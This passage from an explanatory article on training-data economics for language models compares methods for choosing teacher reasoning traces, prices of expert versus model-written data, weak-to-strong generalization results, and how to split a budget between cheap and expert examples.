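Dividing the sum of the ranks by the sum of the surprisals also avoids a problem with predictable tokens. A token with a probability of 0.999 has a rank of 1 and a surprisal of about 0.001, so its own ratio is about 1,000. An ordinary average of such ratios would be meaningless. Dividing the sums is equivalent to averaging the ratios with each one weighted by its token's surprisal, because the weight cancels the ratio's denominator.

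Suppose a student model is given the problem about four bags of sugar, one of them torn, and there are three possible continuations, each five tokens long. All the numbers in this example are invented.

| Continuation | Token probabilities | Ranks | Sum of capped ranks | Sum of surprisals | RSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| So each bag held 6 | 0.9, 0.8, 0.9, 0.8, 0.9 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 5 | 0.76 | 6.56 |
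| Check the torn bag first | 0.1, 0.5, 0.1, 0.8, 0.2 | 3, 1, 2, 1, 2 | 9 | 7.13 | 1.26 |
| Torn halved; residue tally | 0.002, 0.0001, 0.01, 0.001, 0.05 | 40, 250, 12, 60, 5 | 217 | 29.93 | 7.25 |

The student model would probably have generated the first continuation anyway, so training on it would teach the student little. The third is so unlike the student's own output that the student ranks many other words higher. The second has the lowest ratio because it is surprising but still something the student might generate.

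RSR predicted the ranking of the results well for the 11 teachers. The Spearman correlation, which compares two rankings, ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 across the five students and averaged 0.86. The average was 0.49 for surprisal alone, 0.59 for rank alone and 0.23 for the teacher's own score.

These figures are uncertain because they come from only 11 teachers. A correlation of 0.85 for one student is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.5 to 0.96. The average correlation also depended on the cap, at 0.82 with a cap of 500 and 0.70 with a cap of 50. The cap of 100 did best on the same results that the paper uses to show the method's success.

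### Why the most probable response isn't always best

GRAPE would nevertheless choose "So each bag held 6", because it is the most probable of the three. The results for Qwen2.5-7B show the same problem in real traces:

| Teacher | Student's accuracy | Average surprisal | RSR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 52.0 | 0.65 | 2.89 |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 50.0 | 0.77 | 2.95 |
| Nemotron-Super | 48.3 | 0.60 | 3.08 |
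| DeepSeek R1 | 47.8 | 0.83 | 3.00 |
| Magistral-Small | 47.6 | 0.55 | 3.09 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 42.7 | 1.36 | 3.83 |

Magistral-Small's traces were the most probable but ranked second to last. GPT-OSS-20B's traces were the least probable and ranked last, so poor fit also did harm. This may be why perplexity worked better for Harada and colleagues, whose datasets ranged from chat to code and short factual answers. Avoiding the least probable text could matter more among such different datasets than among traces from capable reasoning models.

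Yang and colleagues also compared rules for choosing one of 33 traces for each problem:

| Rule | Qwen3-14B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen2.5-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 70.2 | 22.1 | 45.7 | 53.9 | 27.9 |
| Lowest average surprisal | 73.4 | 23.5 | 46.4 | 53.3 | 28.9 |
| Highest quality, by a judge | 73.4 | 25.6 | 51.8 | 59.1 | 32.8 |
| Lowest RSR | 78.6 | 28.5 | 53.2 | 61.4 | 34.8 |
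| No selection (55,000 traces) | 72.7 | 41.5 | 54.2 | 58.9 | 35.3 |

GRAPE's rule of choosing the most probable trace beat random choice for four of the five students. RSR did better for every student. But training on 11 times as much data without selection beat RSR for three of the five, and by a wide margin for Llama.

Much of RSR's success seems to come from finding teachers that suit every student. Between 45% and 77% of the traces selected with RSR came from QwQ-32B, and training on QwQ-32B's traces alone gave scores only 0.2 to 1.8 points lower. Calculating the ratio with Qwen3-14B for all five students still gave an average correlation of 0.79. In a separate test using 200 traces from each of six teachers, RSR ranked Qwen3-30B-Thinking first for every student. That teacher also scored highest of the six itself, so choosing the strongest teacher would have given the same result.

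### From maths traces to general instructions

All the training data in these experiments was about maths. Yang and colleagues also tested the students on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions. Students trained on traces chosen by RSR averaged 40.4%, compared with 35.3% for those trained on randomly chosen traces, so the benefit can extend to another subject that requires reasoning. The formula can be applied to any text, but the team hasn't tested whether it chooses good answers to requests for recipes, advice or essays, and has no theory that explains why it works.

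RSR would probably work less well on short answers and on answers that contain new facts. The maths traces averaged about 9,000 tokens, so one odd word hardly affected the ratio, but it could decide the ratio of a two-sentence answer. New facts could also raise the ratio in the same way as unfamiliar writing. If a student has never seen a name and ranks its first token below 100th place, with a surprisal of 9, that token's ratio is about 11. An answer that leaves the name out would then score better.

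Comparing answers to different prompts is even harder because the ratio varies with the subject as well as the answer. A developer can't use a low ratio for another tiramisu recipe to decide whether the dataset needs a question about knives.

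## How to divide a budget between expert and cheap data

A developer who can measure what a dataset is worth still has to decide what to buy. When the budget is fixed, each expert example takes the place of some number of cheap ones:

$$B = n_E\,p_E + n_C\,p_C$$

Here $B$ is the budget, $n_E$ and $n_C$ are the numbers of expert and cheap examples, and $p_E$ and $p_C$ are their prices. The best split depends on these prices and on how much one more example of each kind would improve the model.

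### What an example costs

Experts usually charge by the hour. In October 2026, recruiters were offering up to $400 an hour to civil rights lawyers, $170 to physicists and up to $120 to software engineers, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report. But the median of 3,262 advertised rates was only $50 an hour in early December, according to *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs* (2026), from the job board AITraining.jobs. Rates within a field also vary by platform. The same job board's *The AI Training Rate Card* lists a median for law, medicine and finance of $300 an hour at one platform and $24 at another, though the work may be very different.

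The price of an example also depends on how long it takes to write. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese news article, describes a writer who saw an advertisement for copywriting work starting at $45 an hour and joined a project at the data company Mercor. Workers there wrote a question, an ideal answer and a detailed list of criteria for judging answers. Each example took several hours. At $45 an hour, a three-hour example would cost $135 in wages, before review and the company's margin.

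Vendors' own pay figures may be unreliable. Fortune (2026) reported in January that Mercor claimed to pay $86 an hour on average, although some of its listings offered $10. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) reported that by August the company said it was paying 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day. That is about $133 each per day, so either they work short days or most of them earn less than $86 an hour.

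Tasks for reinforcement learning cost more because each needs a reliable automatic grader. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people in the industry for the research group Epoch AI, who reported prices of $200 to $2,000 per task, and in rare cases $20,000. Exclusive rights cost four to five times as much. Developers also use these tasks to generate responses for supervised tuning.

Model-written examples are far cheaper than expert-written ones. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* quotes $15 per million output tokens for Grok 4, an older xAI model. At that price, a 500-token answer costs less than a cent and a 20,000-token reasoning trace costs 30 cents. Prompts, failed attempts and checks add to the cost, and the examples in *Instruct-SkillMix* cost up to 15 cents each. An expert's answer at $135 costs 900 times as much as a 15-cent example.

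Computing costs can narrow the relative price gap between expert and cheap data. Barber and Denain cite an estimate by Mechanize that reinforcement learning uses about $2,400 of computing per task. With computing included, a $200 task would cost $2,600 and a $2,000 task $4,400, so the expensive task would cost less than twice as much as the cheap one, not ten times as much. Mechanize sells training tasks, so it has an interest in this argument. In supervised tuning, the model processes each response only a few times, so computing adds little to the price of an expert's answer.

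### What a strong model learns from a weak one

Cheap labels would be worth little if a model could only copy them, mistakes included. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested whether a strong model could do better than the weak model that labelled its training data. Their method, weak-to-strong training, has three steps:

1. Train a small model on correct labels, then have it label new examples.
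2. Train a large model on the small model's labels.
3. Train another copy of the large model on correct labels, to find out how well it could have done.

They measured success by the share of the performance gap recovered:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{S - W}{C - W}$$

$W$ is the accuracy of the weak model, $S$ that of the strong model trained on the weak model's labels, and $C$ that of the strong model trained on correct labels. If these are 60%, 75% and 90%, the strong model has recovered half the gap between $W$ and $C$. A strong model that copied the weak model perfectly would recover none of it. The similar measure for easy and hard data uses the student's own accuracy before training as its baseline, so the two percentages aren't comparable.

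On 22 yes-or-no language tasks, GPT-4 trained on labels from a model about as capable as GPT-2 typically recovered around half the gap between that model's performance and GPT-4's performance when trained on correct labels. Burns and colleagues raised this to nearly 80% by adding a term to the training objective that rewards the student for confidence in its own predictions, even when they contradict the labels. The size of the improvement is uncertain, because the paper elsewhere gives a starting figure of 25% for the weakest teacher and the strongest student.

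Results were worse on the other two tasks. On chess puzzles, students recovered almost nothing from the weakest teachers, but sometimes over 40% when teacher and student were close in ability. They usually recovered about 10% when predicting which of two chatbot answers people would prefer, the closest of the three tasks to judging open-ended responses.

The method works because the strong model already has much of the ability the labels are meant to teach. Larger students agreed less with their teachers' mistakes than smaller ones did, apparently because those mistakes were hard for them to imitate. But they could still learn the mistakes with enough training, and with unlimited data a student would end up copying its teacher. When the teacher was much weaker than the student, accuracy on the preference task often rose and then fell before the student had seen all the data once.

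*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from theory. It derives limits on the student's error that depend on how good the weak teacher is, and warns against training too long on weak labels. On the language tasks, stopping at the best point would have recovered about 15 percentage points more of the gap than training to the end. Finding that point requires correct labels, so a developer may want to hold back some expert examples.

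### Three regimes

Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, considered spending part of a budget on correct labels, which Burns and colleagues had not. They turned seven datasets into yes-or-no tasks about subjects such as science, grammar and everyday situations. For most experiments, the cheap labels came from Qwen-1.5-0.5B, a very small model trained on 8,000 correct labels for each task. The student was Llama-3-8B.

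The student trained on weak labels until its results on held-out examples stopped improving, then on a separate set of correct labels, which stood in for an expert's work. In the main experiments, a correct label cost $1 and a weak one $0.10, in an invented currency. Held-out examples also counted towards the budget. The table shows the best results at each budget, averaged over three datasets. The last column is calculated from the rounded share of labels.

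| Budget | Accuracy | Accuracy with two examples in the prompt | Weak share of labels | Weak share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $17 | 60% | 63% | 100% | 100% |
| $65 | 70% | 75% | 100% | 100% |
| $257 | 77% | 77% | 90% | about half |
| $1,025 | 82% | 84% | 30% | about 4% |
| $4,097 | 87% | 88% | 0% | 0% |

With a small budget, quantity matters most. A developer with $64 can buy 64 correct labels, which are too few to train the student well, or 640 weak ones that are right more often than not. With a few hundred dollars, a mixture works best, because additional weak labels eventually stop helping and the remaining money is better spent on correct ones. With a large budget, quality matters most, because the developer can afford enough correct labels to do without weak ones. Mallen and Belrose put the start of this range at $1,024, based on an average over five datasets. The table still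 includes a few weak labels at $1,025, which suggests that the boundary isn't sharp.

The third column shows the effect of a few-shot prompt, which places a few labelled examples before each question. Two examples raised accuracy by 5 percentage points at a budget of $65. At other budgets the gain was between zero and 3 points, often no larger than the variation between runs. Using weak rather than correct labels in the prompt made little difference, probably because the examples mainly showed the model what kind of task it was doing. Without training, accuracy with the prompt was only 58%, compared with 50% for guessing.

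Choosing which examples the experts label can also help. After training the student on weak labels, Mallen and Belrose bought correct labels for the questions it was least certain about. This raised accuracy from 77% to 79% with a $257 budget but made no difference at the other budgets. With this method, experts can't start labeling until the first round of training has finished.

These results slightly overstate the benefit of mixtures, because the table reports the best mixture found at each budget, whereas a developer would have to choose one in advance. The budget also excludes the 8,000 correct labels used to make the weak labeller. That is reasonable if the small model stands in for a cheap annotator, but a developer who had those labels could train the student on them directly.

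More capable student models may need fewer expert labels. In a test based on MMLU knowledge questions, 256 correct labels brought out most of the knowledge in Llama-3-70B, while 1,024 weren't reliably enough to do the same for Llama-3-8B. GPT-4o-mini reached 92% with about ten labels, but earlier tuning may have given it an advantage, so this is only weak evidence that the mixed regime moves to smaller budgets as models improve.

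### From yes-or-no labels to open-ended responses

Unlike a yes-or-no label, a cheap response can be partly right. A tiramisu recipe, for example, can have sensible steps and a wrong baking instruction. A model can still learn the form of an answer from it, so the first cheap responses may be worth more than the first weak labels. But the model also learns writing habits from responses, and a set in which one response in five is careless can do serious harm. Expert responses may also fit the model poorly, a problem yes-or-no labels don't have because their wording is the same whoever writes them.

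Mallen and Belrose expect additional difficulties on tasks where a model can give many different answers. The pattern of buying cheap data first, then expert data once the cheap data stops helping, may carry over to open-ended responses, but the dollar thresholds will not. Expert answers can also cost hundreds of times as much as model-written ones, far more than the ten-to-one ratio in the main experiments.

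### One budget at two price ratios

For a developer who buys both kinds of data, the best mixture is the one at which the last dollar spent on each brings the same improvement:

$$\frac{1}{p_E}\,\frac{\partial V}{\partial n_E} = \frac{1}{p_C}\,\frac{\partial V}{\partial n_C}$$

Here $V$ is the value of the dataset, measured by the trained model's test score, and each partial derivative is the gain from one more example of that kind. If a dollar spent on one kind always improves the score more than a dollar spent on the other, the whole budget should go to that kind.

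In the following example, all the numbers are invented. Suppose the score is

$$V = 40 + 20\,\frac{n_C}{n_C+500} + 30\,\frac{n_E}{n_E+100}$$

Cheap examples can add up to 20 points, and the first 500 provide half of that. Expert examples can add up to 30 points, and the first 100 provide half of that. The budget is $10,000 and an expert example costs $100. The table compares prices of $10 and $1 per cheap example, which make expert examples 10 and 100 times as expensive.

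| Spent on cheap examples | Expert examples | Cheap examples at $10 | Score | Cheap examples at $1 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 100 | 0 | 55.0 | 0 | 55.0 |
| $2,500 | 75 | 250 | 59.5 | 2,500 | 69.5 |
| $5,000 | 50 | 500 | 60.0 | 5,000 | 68.2 |
| $7,500 | 25 | 750 | 58.0 | 7,500 | 64.8 |
| $10,000 | 0 | 1,000 | 53.3 | 10,000 | 59.0 |

When cheap examples cost $10 each, the best mixture is about 415 cheap examples and 58 expert ones, with 41% of the money going to cheap data. At $1 each, it is about 2,665 cheap examples and 73 expert ones, with 27% going to cheap data. The developer buys six times as many cheap examples at the lower price but spends less on them, because they add very little after the first few thousand. At 10 cents each, cheap data's share of the budget falls to about 10%.

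The best split also depends on the size of the budget. If cheap examples cost $10 each, a developer with less than about $770 should buy only those, as in the regime where quantity matters most.

The formula assumes that cheap examples never make the model worse and that the model learns different things from the two kinds of data. If it could also learn from expert examples what it learns from cheap ones, a large enough budget could make the cheap ones pointless, as Mallen and Belrose found. A developer can replace the invented curves with measured ones by training on a few small sets of each kind and on some mixtures.

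### Many samples from a weaker model or few from a stronger one

Model-written data also varies in price, since a larger model needs more computing for every token. Bansal, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Smaller, Weaker, Yet Better*, compared teachers at equal cost instead of taking the same number of responses from each. The computing needed to write a token is roughly proportional to the number of parameters, so if solutions are equally long,

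$$S_{\text{weak}} = \frac{P_{\text{strong}}}{P_{\text{weak}}}\,S_{\text{strong}}$$

Here $P$ is a model's number of parameters and $S$ is the number of solutions it writes per problem. Gemma2-27B has three times as many parameters as Gemma2-9B, so one solution from the larger model takes as much compute as three from the smaller.

Extra attempts can make up for lower ability. Suppose the stronger model solves a problem 50% of the time and the weaker one 30% of the time. Three independent attempts by the weaker model give at least one correct solution with probability $1 - 0.7^3$, or about 66%, compared with 50% for one attempt by the stronger model.

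Bansal and colleagues sampled solutions to the MATH training problems from Gemma2-9B and Gemma2-27B and kept those with the right final answer. Given equal compute, the weaker 9B model solved 11% more problems than the 27B model at the smaller of two budgets and 6% more at the larger. It also produced about twice as many different correct solutions per problem. However, in a manual check of 50 solutions from each model, the 9B model's solutions reached the right answer through faulty reasoning 7% more often.

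They repeated the test with two Google models whose sizes aren't public, so they used prices instead. In August 2024, Gemini 1.5 Pro cost $10.50 per million output tokens and Gemini 1.5 Flash $0.30, so one solution from Pro cost as much as 35 from Flash. The table shows the percentage increase in a student's MATH score from training on the weaker teacher's solutions instead of the stronger teacher's.

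| Student | Gemma2: 3 weak or 1 strong | Gemma2: 30 weak or 10 strong | Gemini: 35 weak or 1 strong | Gemini: 5 weak or 1 strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | +6.0% | +5.8% | +31.6% | +19.1% |
| Gemma2-9B | +3.8% | +2.0% | +14.4% | +9.8% |
| Gemma2-27B | +5.8% | +4.3% | +10.9% | +5.7% |

The weaker teacher's data was better in every case, even in the last column, where it cost only a seventh as much. Its higher rate of faulty reasoning didn't carry over to the students. But when Bansal and colleagues took one solution per problem from each Gemma2 teacher, the stronger teacher's data was better, so the weaker teacher's advantage came from its larger number of attempts.

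The advantage of cheap data also depends on being able to check answers. Without a check, more than 65% of the Gemma2 solutions were wrong, and student models did slightly better when trained on the stronger teacher's solutions. Training on Flash's solutions still gave better results than training on Pro's, but Gemma-7B and Gemma2-9B did better with five unchecked Flash solutions per problem than with 35, probably because the larger set contained more wrong ones.

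For general requests, which have no single correct answer, Bansal and colleagues trained models on either 35 responses from Flash or one from Pro for each of 5,000 OpenAssistant prompts. The models trained on Flash's responses did better on IFEval, by 12.8% for Gemma2-9B. IFEval tests only whether a model follows explicit constraints, so this doesn't show that the Flash-trained models gave better advice or recipes.

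These comparisons match only the cost of generating data, and one response per prompt is the smallest amount a developer can buy from the stronger model. With more money, the stronger model's share of solved problems may catch up with the weaker model's, as the shrinking advantage of Gemma2-9B suggests. Splitting the money between both teachers didn't reliably help. Five solutions from Gemma2-27B plus 15 from Gemma2-9B worked slightly better than either teacher alone for one student and worse for the other two.

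A weaker teacher can be the better choice even without extra samples, as Yang and colleagues found in 2026 when they compared 11 reasoning models as teachers.

### How much human data to keep

For some tasks, cheap data can replace most human-made data, but not all of it. In *A Little Human Data Goes A Long Way*, Ashok and May (2025) tested this on eight fact-checking and question-answering datasets. Replacing up to 90% of the human-made examples with model-written ones lowered performance only slightly, but replacing the last 10% caused severe declines. Adding as few as 125 human-made examples to purely synthetic training data improved the models, and matching that gain with synthetic data alone took roughly ten times as many additional examples.

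If one human-made example is as useful as ten synthetic ones, it is the better buy only when it costs less than ten times as much. If synthetic examples cost 15 cents each, the human-made one must cost less than $1.50. A quick yes-or-no judgement might cost that little, but a $135 expert answer is far above the limit. At current prices, expert answers are therefore worth buying mainly when more synthetic data would no longer help, or when the expert can supply knowledge the model lacks.

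Other studies from 2025 also found that cheap data is most useful when a developer has little else. In *Optimizing Cost-Efficiency with LLM-Generated Training Data for Conversational Semantic Frame Analysis*, Matta, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried many budgets for labelling the meaning of conversations, and found that a larger share of model-generated data worked better at smaller budgets. In *LLMs vs Established Text Augmentation Techniques for Classification*, Cegin, Simko and Brusilovsky (2025) compared language models with older methods of making new training examples from existing ones. The language models were worth their cost only when there were very few examples to start from, and the older methods often gave similar or better accuracy.

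All three studies used tasks with short or structured answers, and language models have improved since. In Mallen and Belrose's experiments, mixing cheap and expert labels helped less when the cheap labels came from a larger version of the weak model, because those labels were more effective on their own.
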